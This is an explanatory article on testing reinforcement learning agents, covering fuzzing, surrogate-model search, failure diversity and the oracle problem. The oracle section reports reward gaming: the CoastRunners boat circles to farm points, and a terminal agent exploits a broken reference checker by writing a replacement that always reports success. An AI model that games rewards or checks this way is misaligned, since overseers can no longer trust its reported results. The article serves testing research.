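# Testing reinforcement learning agents with non-expert users, compared with automated test generation

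## What is tested, and who does the testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for robot control, traffic control, driving and games. Testing an agent means running it in chosen situations to find those in which it fails. Much of the research concerns automated test generation, in which software produces test cases likely to make the agent fail. Other researchers have had people do the testing, including some who know nothing about how the agent works.

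For example, the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes a motorway driving task in highway-env, an open-source simulator. By default, the road has four lanes and fifty other cars. Once a second, the agent observes the positions and speeds of the cars around it and chooses an action, such as changing lane or speeding up. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions. An episode is one complete run from a starting situation. Here it lasts 40 seconds unless the car crashes first, so the agent makes at most 40 decisions.

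The reward depends mainly on speed and collisions. With the default speed range of 20 to 30 metres per second, the general formula on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page becomes

reward = a × (speed − 20) / 10 − b × collision

where *collision* is 1 if the car has hit something and 0 otherwise, and the developer sets the weights a and b. Driving on the right also earns reward. The software then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, for a practical reason: if driving could earn negative reward, an agent might learn to crash on purpose, since a crash ends the episode and stops the losses.

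### What an average hides

Developers usually judge an agent by its average total reward over many episodes. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) object that this number gives little insight into the agent's behaviour, so a flaw can pass evaluation and surface only after deployment. In the motorway task, an agent earns at most 1 per decision and 40 per episode. If it drives perfectly except that once in 10,000 episodes it crashes at the first decision and earns nothing, it averages 39.996. A slightly slower agent that never crashes might average 39.6, so a developer comparing average rewards would pick the agent that crashes.

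The reward of a single episode can be just as uninformative. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish runs that nearly failed from other successful runs.

Counting crashes over random episodes is a more direct method, but it needs many episodes. If the motorway agent crashes once in 10,000 episodes on average, a tester who runs 1,000 independent random episodes will see no crash about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the general rule that a tester needs at least 1/ε random episodes to gain confidence that the failure rate is below ε. Even 10,000 episodes would show no crash about 37% of the time, and a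 tester would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

How much this matters depends on the agent. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) measured failure rates over 1,000 random starting configurations. Their agents included one for CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and one for MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Uesato's team worked with a simulated humanoid that earns reward for standing. The last two columns are calculated from the failure rates in the same way as above.

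| Agent | Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 random episodes all pass | Random episodes for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA agent of Kang and colleagues | 7.2% | practically nil | about 40 |
| MountainCar agent of Kang and colleagues | 1.1% | about 0.002% | about 270 |
| Motorway example | 0.01% | about 90% | about 30,000 |
| Humanoid of Uesato and colleagues | 1 in 110,000 | about 99% | about 330,000 |

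Kang's team deliberately chose robust agents for their comparison of test generators, but even these fail at least a hundred times as often as the motorway agent. Random testing finds many failures in them, and on the simpler tasks it was competitive with purpose-built methods. A tester, whether a person or a program, who does well on such agents will not necessarily do well on one that almost never fails.

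The humanoid, the harder case, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would still find no failures about one time in fifteen. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never failed under random testing, so it could not distinguish the reliable ones from the rest.

### Failures, faults and bugs in the training program

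A failure is a visible wrong outcome or decision, and a fault is the underlying defect that causes failures. Suppose the motorway agent has never learned to brake when cars fill both neighbouring lanes. It may then hit a lorry in one episode, a van in another and a slow car in a third, which would be three failures from one fault. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester should not simply collect as many failures as possible, since a hundred similar crashes may reveal no more than one. However, the field uses these terms loosely. The same paper uses "faults" as shorthand for the starting situations that trigger them, so a count of faults in one study may be a count of failures in another.

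A failure can be a poor decision rather than a crash. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) had people watch an agent play a strategy game built on StarCraft 2. They defined a failure as a visible decision that falls short of the particular user's standards, even if the agent later recovers from it, and a fault as an error in the reasoning behind the agent's decisions.

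Bugs in the training program are distinct from faults in the policy. *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the mistakes that developers make when they train agents, based on 2,787 posts and code-repository items. The most common was a poorly designed reward function, with 15 instances; others included too few training episodes and flags that fail to mark the end of an episode properly. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, 2024) notes that such mistakes often produce odd behaviour with no error message, which makes them hard to spot. They can cause faults in the policy, but a policy can also have faults when the program is correct, for instance because training never included a certain kind of traffic. A user who watches the car sees only what the policy does, so they cannot tell whether a bug in the training program caused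 a fault.

### The four jobs of testing

Testing a trained policy involves finding a situation to test, judging the outcome, writing a reusable check and locating the cause of any failure. One tester may do all four tasks, or people and programs may divide them.

A test case is a starting situation or environment setting in which the agent runs and a person or program judges it. In the CARLA experiments of Kang and colleagues, each test case was a list of 66 numbers that fixed the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A program can generate thousands of variations on such a list, for example by fuzzing, which repeatedly alters earlier test cases and keeps the promising ones. A person is more likely to start from an idea of what makes the task hard. Lin and colleagues listed such ideas (more vehicles on the road in CARLA, a higher starting speed in a moon-landing task) and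 built a generator that tries the hard settings first, so human insight and automated search can be combined. A test case also has to be solvable, because a collision that no driver could avoid reveals nothing about the agent. Kang's team therefore counted a failure only when a second, independently trained policy completed the same task.

The oracle is whatever decides whether the agent passed, and it may be a program or a person. A simulator can register a collision by itself, but somebody must either set a minimum distance or watch and decide whether a car drove too close to the one in front.

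The paper reports that human judges are still the usual oracle for reinforcement learning programs. Kang's team needed no human judges for its fuzzing experiments, because a fall or a collision is easy to define in code.

A check is a written rule that an agent's behaviour or predictions must satisfy and that anyone can rerun. For motorway driving, it might require a two-second gap to the car ahead. Lam and colleagues had people write rules for an agent that plans by predicting the next states of a strategy game. One rule flagged every prediction in which a base regained health, which is impossible in that game. Once a person has written a rule, the software applies it to every recorded prediction.

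Locating the cause means tracing a failure to the fault behind it. Participants in the study by Khanna and colleagues did this by clicking on the faulty part of a diagram of the agent's predictions. In one case, the agent predicted that its enemy would field two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building for them and each building makes one per round. Locating faults this way requires seeing the agent's reasoning, which isn't possible with a policy that turns observations straight into actions. Locating causes also gets little attention in the testing literature. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) sorts 49 studies under objectives, test generation, oracles and adequacy (whether the tests cover enough), with no separate heading for causes.

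### Who the testers are

Researchers use "user" and "non-expert" for different kinds of people. A layperson has no training in AI and no special knowledge of the task. A domain-knowledgeable user knows the task well but not how the developers built the agent. An AI-trained participant has studied AI or reinforcement learning but did not help build the agent being tested, and a developer builds agents. The first two labels depend on the task. Most people with a driving licence know a good deal about motorways, but many of them would be laypeople when watching a StarCraft match.

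Few studies recruited laypeople. Most of the user studies recruited AI students or experienced gamers. Khanna's team excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI or machine learning but required at least ten hours of experience with strategy games, so its 65 participants knew the domain. Lam's team recruited AI researchers. Bouchoucha tested a debugging tool with 15 experts and developers. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes its 13 participants as "non-experts in reinforcement learning", but they were students and university staff, and eight had computer science backgrounds.

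Results from one group of testers do not necessarily apply to another. Someone who has never played the game cannot see that a purchase was foolish, and someone who has never studied machine learning may not think to look for a prediction that breaks the rules. In the case study behind *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), people with technical knowledge of computing differed markedly from others in how understandable they found the same explanations and how much confidence these gave them. *Sensible AI* (2022) adds that a background in machine learning sets expectations that can lead people to rely on explanations too much or too little, and that explanations can make end users more likely to accept an output whether or not it is correct. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns how people respond to explanations and not how many failures they find. It is still a reason for caution,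 because many user studies show testers an explanation.

Some studies give different groups different tasks. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), the researchers overrode the agent's decisions at ten moments in each task and tested whether their system helped developers spot the abnormal behaviour. End users instead rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew when the agent would work. The developers' task has right answers, whereas the end users' ratings measure confidence, which may be misplaced.

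People who test an agent also differ from people who help to train it. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, people rate the agent's behaviour, advise it or demonstrate the task, and their input changes the policy. During evaluation, people examine a trained policy and decide whether it is ready for use. In the survey, domain experts make that decision, and end users are involved only at deployment. Some studies mix the roles. The participants in *Interactive Explanations* repaired a bot that plays *Super Mario Bros.* and adjusted its style to their taste, on a level the researchers had designed to make it fail at three points. Their success is some evidence about repair, but little evidence about whether they would have found unknown failures.

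### The case for users and the case for automation

None of these user studies compared its participants with an automated test generator on the same agent, so each argument for either approach must be assessed using evidence from separate experiments.

The argument for testing with users is that they know what they want from an agent and notice problems that nobody specified. The developers of highway-env chose not to reward a safe following distance. They expect agents to learn it in training, because a car that keeps its distance copes better when the car in front brakes. An agent that doesn't learn it may tailgate for many episodes without a collision, and a program that checks only for collisions will pass it. A passenger would probably complain within a minute. Khanna and colleagues argue that in many settings there is no objective standard at all, since only the person concerned knows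 the circumstances and several responses might turn out well. They told their participants, "If you think it’s a problem, it’s a problem." But two users may disagree, or may object to a sound decision because they have misunderstood the task. For the argument to hold, people must find failures that a programmed oracle misses, and other people must agree that they are failures.

Automated testing can run many episodes, repeat them and reach rare situations. A person watching 40-second motorway episodes in real time would need about 111 hours to get through 10,000 of them, which contain one crash on average. A program can run them unattended and rerun the same set after every change to the agent. It can also choose starting situations more effectively than random selection. Uesato and colleagues did this with a predictor trained on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent. For the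 humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33. That result depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, and on a simulator that can detect a fall from the height of the head. Sunba and colleagues list simple tasks and underdeveloped oracles among the main limits of the field's evidence, so gains of this size may not extend to failures that are harder to define.

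## How software searches for situations in which the agent fails

A test generator can beat random sampling only if it has some information about which situations are dangerous. Most generators get this information from the rewards of earlier runs or from failures during the agent's training. Both sources can be misleading, and the ranking of the generators depends on the agent, the number of tests and what the researchers count.

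### One round of fuzzing

In 2022 Pang and colleagues published MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that many later studies use as a benchmark. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts step by step. MDPFuzz needs only the states the agent passes through and the reward it earns, not access to the agent's internals. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) set out the algorithm line by line and then tested it again.

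The fuzzer first draws a pool of random starting situations, called seeds. It runs the agent from each seed and again from a slightly altered copy. The difference in total reward between the two runs is the seed's sensitivity. If moving a lorry by half a metre cuts the motorway agent's reward from 36 to 30, the sensitivity is 6. High sensitivity means that small changes matter in that situation, so a few more might make the agent fail.

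The program then repeats the following round until its budget runs out:

1. It chooses a seed, with a probability proportional to sensitivity. If the pool held three seeds with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, it would choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.
2. It makes a small random change to the seed, for example to the position or speed of another car.
3. It runs the agent from the altered situation and records the reward and the sequence of states.
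4. It scores the run. A programmed rule checks for a failure, and the fuzzer compares the reward with that of the original seed and estimates how unfamiliar the sequence of states is.
5. It keeps or discards the test case. A failing case goes on the list of results. A passing case joins the pool if it earned less reward than the original seed or if its states were unfamiliar enough. The fuzzer drops all other cases.

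Suppose the agent earned a reward of 36 on the original seed and 33 on the altered one, without crashing on the altered one. The altered case joins the pool, and a later round may change it again. The search can therefore lower the reward from 36 to 33 to 27 and finally cause a crash, through changes that would each have been harmless alone.

To measure unfamiliarity, MDPFuzz calculates

density = p(s₀) × the product over all steps of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

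where sₜ is the state at step t. The term p(sₜ) is high if earlier runs often visited similar states, and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) is high if they often contained similar pairs of consecutive states. A low density therefore means that the run went somewhere new. The fuzzer gets these values from two Gaussian mixture models, which are weighted sums of bell curves fitted to the states seen so far. This novelty estimate was the main feature of Pang's method.

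### Whether the novelty estimate helps

Pang's team tested four agents for 12 hours each and found more failures with the novelty estimate than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the code. In one task, the program stored references to the starting situations instead of copies, so the pool filled with the final states of episodes. The fuzzer then altered situations in which the agents had already failed or finished. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about a fifth of the alterations changed nothing. With the bugs fixed, a simpler fuzzer without the novelty estimate found more failures on three of the four agents.

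They then rewrote both versions from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven agents, using 5,000 tests per run. Both versions beat random testing on six agents. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full version on every agent, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. On every task except CARLA, the full version spent more time calculating novelty than running the agent. This is good evidence that the gains came from sensitivity and reward, and that calculating novelty, the most elaborate part of the method, added computing time without finding more failures.

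The seventh agent, a lunar lander, failed in only about 0.5% of situations, and all three methods performed equally on it. The researchers ran it from four million evenly spaced starting situations and found that its failures were bunched together. Neither fuzzer exploited this bunching, although a guided search should.

### Why reward is a weak guide to rare failures

Lin and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent earns a high reward almost everywhere, so there may be no gradual decline in reward for a search to follow. They tested four agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and measured how many tests each test generator needed to find its first failure. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions for three of the generators.

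| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Tests to first failure: random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Tests to first failure: MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Tests to first failure: hard settings first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

In Cart Pole, where every successful run earns the same reward, MDPFuzz's reward-guided search needed almost five times as many tests as random sampling. In Lunar Lander, some situations that the agent handles safely also earn a low reward, which draws the search away from the failures. Mountain Car suits this kind of search much better because a band of low-reward situations surrounds the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there.

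The figure of 96 tests understates the testing involved in MDPFuzz's search, because it excludes 2,000 random situations that the researchers first supplied, in all of which the agent had passed. A tester who drew 2,000 random situations for this agent would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure before any fuzzing began. For the humanoid, the researchers switched off the novelty estimate because it took about 553 seconds per test case.

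The generator in the last row, which Lin and colleagues built, places each new test as far as possible from the existing ones. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and has been tested at 0.3 and 0.8, the generator tries 0 next, because 0 is 0.3 from the nearest test and the midpoint, 0.55, is only 0.25 away. It therefore favours extreme values, which are often the hardest, while still spreading its tests over the whole range. If the hardest values lie in the middle, a person can direct more tests there.

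Based on the averages in the table, this approach needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random sampling. It depends on a good guess about which situations are hard for the agent. In Mountain Car, the researchers expected trouble near the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5, but the failures clustered around −0.3, so some of the early tests went to the wrong place. On the humanoid, 20 repetitions were too few to show a significant advantage over two of the rival methods. The researchers also made the guesses themselves. A layperson could probably suggest that more traffic makes driving harder, but the study included no laypeople, so it provides little evidence of how well they would guess.

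### Learning from failures during training

Where reward doesn't help predict failures, records from the agent's training may. An agent fails often while it is learning, and the training software can log the settings and outcome of each episode. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on such a log, used it to rank a large pool of random situations, and ran the agent only in those with the highest predicted risk. With their humanoid, this took fewer runs to find failures than random sampling did, an early demonstration that learned search can be more efficient when failures are rare. However, the method can only choose from the situations in the random pool.

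Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, went further with INDAGO, a tool that alters situations to raise the predicted risk of failure. It predicts that risk with a small neural network trained on the agent's training log, leaving out the earliest part because an agent early in training fails almost everywhere. One of the three agents they tested parks a car in highway-env, the simulator used in the motorway example. A test case for this agent specifies the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and which spaces other cars occupy.

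Suppose the agent failed during training in a layout with a car beside its target space, but later learned to handle it. INDAGO calculates which setting most influences the predicted risk. If it is the heading, the tool turns the car, perhaps until it faces away from the target, and predicts the risk again. It repeats such changes while the predicted risk keeps rising, a method known as hill climbing. The agent runs only after the search ends, so each step requires a quick calculation and no simulation.

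INDAGO can also use a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of test cases. The algorithm favours cases with a high predicted risk, swaps settings between pairs of them, makes small changes and repeats the process. For example, it might combine the target space of one layout with the parked cars of another.

STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, applies genetic search to the course of an episode as well as its start. According to Lin and colleagues, the tool converts the sequence of states into zeros and ones, which a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) uses to estimate the probability of failure. The search then favours episodes with high estimates. The conversion relies on the agent's Q-values, its internal estimates of the future reward from each action, so testers need access to the agent's internals, which MDPFuzz does not require.

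Biagiola and Tonella compared INDAGO with Uesato's method on the parking agent, a humanoid and a simulated self-driving car. Each method proposed 100 situations per run, with 5 or 30 seconds of search for each, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. Overall, INDAGO found 50% more failures, although its predictor was inaccurate. On unseen parking episodes, only 24% of the failures it predicted were real, and it identified only 17% of the actual failures. Such a predictor can still help a search, which needs only a rough indication of which changes make failure more likely.

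A predictor of this kind sees only the starting settings and the final outcome. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, also used the record of every step in between. They trained a model that predicts what the agent will do next and how its surroundings will respond, so that it can play out an entire episode without the simulator. For each proposed situation, DreamTest generates several such episodes and calculates

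risk score = the sum over all steps of (probability that the episode ends at this step) × (predicted failure at this step)

and then averages the scores. If an episode has a 70% chance of ending at step 20 with a failure prediction of 0.9, and a 30% chance of ending at step 40 with a prediction of 0.1, it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

With a budget of 50 simulator runs, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking agent, 21.5 in a humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, a driving task. The best of the other predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, respectively. These figures use the best search algorithm for each method and agent, and the difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz and random testing found fewer than one new failure on the two car tasks and at most four on the humanoid. But a fuzzer has little time to build on what it finds in 50 runs,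 so this result matters most where each run takes a lot of time or computation.

Simulating the episode helped DreamTest most where the outcome depended on a long series of decisions. For DonkeyCar, DreamTest scored 0.393 with simulated episodes and 0.177 without them, on a scale where 1 means every failure is ranked above every pass. For the humanoid, removing the simulated episodes barely changed the score, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

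### Old labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues also identified two problems in how researchers had evaluated methods that learn from training logs. The first is that the labels go out of date. If an agent fails in a parking layout and then trains for another 2,000 episodes, the log still records a failure, even though the finished agent may park there successfully. A predictor can then score well by predicting mistakes that the agent made during training but no longer makes.

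They reran most of the logged situations with the finished agents. For the parking agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. These changes affected only 2% of the labels but roughly three-fifths of the recorded failures, because the agent had failed so rarely. In DonkeyCar, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures, so the finished agent failed slightly more often than in the log. Some of these changes may reflect randomness in the simulator, since one rerun does not show how an agent usually behaves. DreamTest kept its lead under the new labels, which makes its advantage more credible.

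The second problem is that a search may find failures that are already in the log. Hill climbing and genetic search often start from recorded failures and can return them unchanged or barely changed. In DonkeyCar, DreamTest combined with genetic search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of recorded failures. Only 3.8 were new, compared with 12.2 when DreamTest instead ranked a fresh pool of random situations.

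INDAGO's 50% advantage may come partly from failures that the developers could have found in the log, because several versions of the tool start from recorded failures, whereas Uesato's method draws new situations. Removing exact copies does not fully solve this problem. Xu and colleagues treated two situations as the same only if every setting matched to four decimal places, so a failure can still count as new because the car started a few millimetres further left.

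### Counting failures and counting faults

New failures may still all come from one fault, so quality-diversity search looks for failures that differ from each other. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in their paper on fault diversity. A person first chooses a few features that describe an agent's behaviour, and the algorithm divides their possible values into a grid. For the motorway agent, the features might be average speed and the share of time in the right-hand lane. In the common version, MAP-Elites, each cell keeps only the test case in which the agent did worst, for example the one with the lowest reward. The grid then keeps only one of a hundred similar crashes at high speed, but it also keeps a single crash at low speed because that belongs in a different cell.

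Kang and colleagues compared this method with random testing and four other generators: a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication, CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz. CureFuzz favours situations that a small neural network predicts poorly, which suggests they are new. G-Model produces unusual situations with a generative diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops runs early when they resemble previous ones. Each method had 12 hours per agent, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They then grouped the failures by the path the agent followed.

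| | BipedalWalker: failures | BipedalWalker: groups | CARLA: failures | CARLA: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on both agents. In CARLA, however, its 291 failures fell into only two groups. Random testing found about half as many, but they fell into six groups. Quality-diversity search did no better than random testing at finding different groups, at least as this study defined them. On MountainCar, the third agent, the top three methods found between 5,455 and 5,861 failures each, and all six methods' failures fell into two groups. The CARLA results are also unstable, since the counts for MDPFuzz and quality-diversity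 search varied between runs by more than half of their averages.

MDPFuzz succeeded here, but in the study by Lin and colleagues it was no faster than random testing on three of four agents. Two differences between the studies could explain this. The agents that Kang and colleagues tested fail far more often than Lin's, and the studies measured different things. Once a fuzzer has found a dangerous region, it can produce many more failures nearby, which raises the total but does not shorten the search for the first failure.

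The better method also depends on whether the budget is set in time or in number of tests. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran about 359,000 tests, of which 3.3% were failures, while quality-diversity search ran about 132,000, of which 5.6% were failures. A team with a fast simulator would prefer MDPFuzz because it found more failures in total. A team that tests a physical robot and pays for every run might prefer quality-diversity search, since a larger share of its tests were failures.

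These counts don't measure how many faults an agent has. Kang and colleagues call two crashes unique if either the starting situation or the path differs. They argue that a car might hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as a misjudgement in one case and a slow response in the other. But both crashes could just as easily have the same cause. Counting groups comes closer to counting faults. When the researchers examined four falls of the walking robot, the two from one group were forward falls after a loss of support at low speed, and the two from another were backward falls. Four examples are too few to establish that each group has its own cause. Because the number of groups depends on how finely the researchers divide the data, Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. They still describe the groups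 only as proxies for faults.

Retraining is another way to look for shared faults, because if two failures have the same cause, training the agent on one should help with the other. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot separately on the failures from each method, using the same number of recorded steps each time, and then ran all six generators again. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 failures before this experiment, but training on its failures reduced the number that every generator found, by between 2% and 79.5%. Training on the failures from quality-diversity search reduced that method's count by 41.5% but raised the count for MDPFuzz by 30.7%.

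A small, varied set of failures can be more useful for repairing an agent than thousands of similar ones. But after retraining on the failures SeqDivFuzz found, the robot failed in 1.6% of 1,000 separate random situations, the same rate as before. The retraining may have changed where it fails without making it more reliable overall.

### What people still supply

People must make a series of decisions before any of these searches can run unattended. Some researchers have tried to automate more of this preparation. A search may need example runs to start from, which an expert can provide by demonstrating the task. Tappler and colleagues generate these runs by fuzzing instead. In another of their methods, summarised by Biagiola and Tonella, the program looks for a run that completes the task and backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The points just before those states, where the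 agent can still avoid them by choosing the right action, become test cases. This removes the need for an expert, but someone must still define what counts as unsafe.

People also set the range of situations that a search may explore. For the parking task, developers decided how far the car could start from the centre of the car park and ruled out layouts with another car in the target space, which would make the task unsolvable. Such limits can hide failures. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's lunar lander experiment, the landscape was the same in every test and only the initial push on the spacecraft varied, so no search could have found a failure caused by difficult terrain. A user who watched a few landings might ask what happens on steeper ground, but none of these studies gave users the chance.

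A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. The simulator's speed also limits how many tests the search can run. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, each CARLA test took roughly 20 seconds, so 12 hours allowed only about 2,000 tests, compared with more than 600,000 random tests in MountainCar.

Finally, a person defines what counts as failure. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid robot passed if it was still upright after 300 steps, whereas Lin and colleagues required 1,000. A robot that falls at step 600 would pass the first test and fail the second. The robot is supposed to walk in both studies, but it would pass either test by standing still for the whole episode.

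## Deciding whether the agent has failed

A test generator can run an agent in thousands of situations, but the runs are of little use unless a person or a program can judge whether the agent behaved wrongly. Software engineers call the difficulty of making this judgment the oracle problem. A tester can check a calculator by working out the right answer and comparing it with the output, but nobody can list the correct decision at every moment of a 40-second drive, and several ways of driving may be equally good.

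An oracle can wrongly pass bad behaviour that its rules don't cover, or wrongly fail the agent for an outcome that no agent could have prevented.

### Crash conditions

Most of the test generators in the previous section relied on a crash condition, a short rule that fails the agent if it enters a bad state. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a spacecraft that passes if it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. Such a rule takes little computation to check and leaves little room for disagreement about the result.

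However, the agent can do anything that the rule doesn't mention and still pass. Many test generators for self-driving cars fail a car only if it leaves its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what this misses. One car drove through a red light, and another ignored a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed towards solid posts, but both passed because they stayed in their lanes. A developer can add rules for red lights and speed bumps, but somebody has to think of those rules first.

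Crash conditions also produce false alarms. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, used a program to search for safe landings from the situations in which their lunar lander had crashed. They concluded that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Their fuzzer creates situations partly by firing the engines at random for a few steps, which can make a crash unavoidable before the agent takes control.

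### Reward thresholds and the boat race

With a reward threshold, an episode counts as a failure if the agent earns less than a set amount. Testers do not need a separate list of bad states, because the simulator already calculates the reward. The threshold can also catch poor performance that does not end in a crash, such as driving too slowly. But any mistake in the design of the reward carries over into the test.

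The best-known example is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets beside the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players without having to finish the course.

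No reward threshold could have failed the circling boat without also failing every boat that finished the race normally, because circling earned more points than a boat can get by completing the course that way. A spectator who knows only that it is a race can see that something is wrong.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In a simple potential-based scheme, each position on the course has a value, and the agent earns the increase in value when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back. A full circle would then earn nothing, whereas every circle in CoastRunners earned more points.

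A program could also have detected the boat's failure, but only if someone had thought to check whether the boat crossed the finishing line. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback during training might have prevented the circling, but did not report testing this. The circling is also obvious to anyone who watches a single episode, including the developers. The example is therefore good evidence that the training reward makes a poor oracle, but weaker evidence that users would notice failures that developers overlook.

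### Comparison with another agent

Another approach is to compare the agent's decisions with those of a stronger agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) simulates a judge in this way. The researchers first trained a policy in the environment where the agent would eventually work, and used its Q-values (estimates of future reward) to calculate

gap = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a)

where s is the situation, a\* is the best action according to the stronger policy and a is the action that the agent chose. Suppose that staying in lane is worth 30, braking 29 and accelerating 12. An agent that brakes has a gap of 1. A strict judge who tolerates a gap of only 0.5 would record a failure, and a lenient one who tolerates 5 would not. Both would object to accelerating, which has a gap of 18.

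This oracle can catch a poor decision that happens to do no harm, which a crash condition misses. Its main weakness is that it needs a very good policy for the same task, and a developer who had one could use it instead of the agent.

The comparison also fails if the reference is wrong. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a command-line agent that had to write a replacement for a program that checks whether a software version meets a condition, such as being 1.0.0 or later. The oracle compared the replacement's answers with those of the original program. But the original was broken and reported success every time, even for version 0.9.0. The agent discovered this while trying examples, wrote a replacement that always reported success, and received the full reward.

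Testers can look for such defects by testing the oracle itself. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight checks for doing this. Researchers planted seven classes of defect in three scoring programs, two that score language-model agents on customer-service tasks and one that they wrote for the study. The checks detected every class in all three programs, but the evidence is narrow because the two customer-service tasks share the same scoring code.

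### Unsolvable tests

Comparing the agent with others can also help to filter out unsolvable tests, which no agent could pass. Kang's team used a second policy for this. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of policies, in a method called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection.

Each policy in the set runs the proposed test, and the program scores the test's difficulty as the share of policies that fail. If they all fail, the score is 0, because no run has shown that the test is solvable. With 15 policies, a test that 14 fail scores 14/15, or 0.93, while a test that all 15 fail scores 0. The program keeps the highest-scoring test in each cell of a quality-diversity grid based on how the policies behave.

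Betten and colleagues checked whether other policies could pass the tests that an agent failed. They used small versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps, and collected at least 20,000 failures of one agent in each game with MDPFuzz. The share of these tests that at least one of 15 strong policies could pass was 89% in Seaquest, 74% in Asterix, 63% in Breakout and 38% in Space Invaders. A plain count of failures in Space Invaders would therefore consist mostly of tests that none of the 15 policies could pass.

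The researchers suspect that many of these remaining tests are unsolvable but have not proved it. Their policies all came from the same training script, so they may share a weakness. In that case, the filter would discard the failures common to every agent, which most need attention. A skilled human player who survived from the same starting point would show that the test was solvable, but the study did not include any players.

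The filter makes the tests more useful for other agents. Twenty further policies failed the selected tests 5 to 17 percentage points more often than tests chosen with a single policy. However, each test needs 15 runs instead of one, although the gains shrank as more policies were added.

### Easier versions of the same situation

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the same agent in two related situations and checks whether the results have the expected relationship, called a metamorphic relation. This requires neither a correct answer nor a second agent. For example, some tests of driving software require a car to slow down by 25% in rain. Setting that rule requires knowing how much a car should slow down, whereas Eniser and colleagues need to know only which of two situations is easier.

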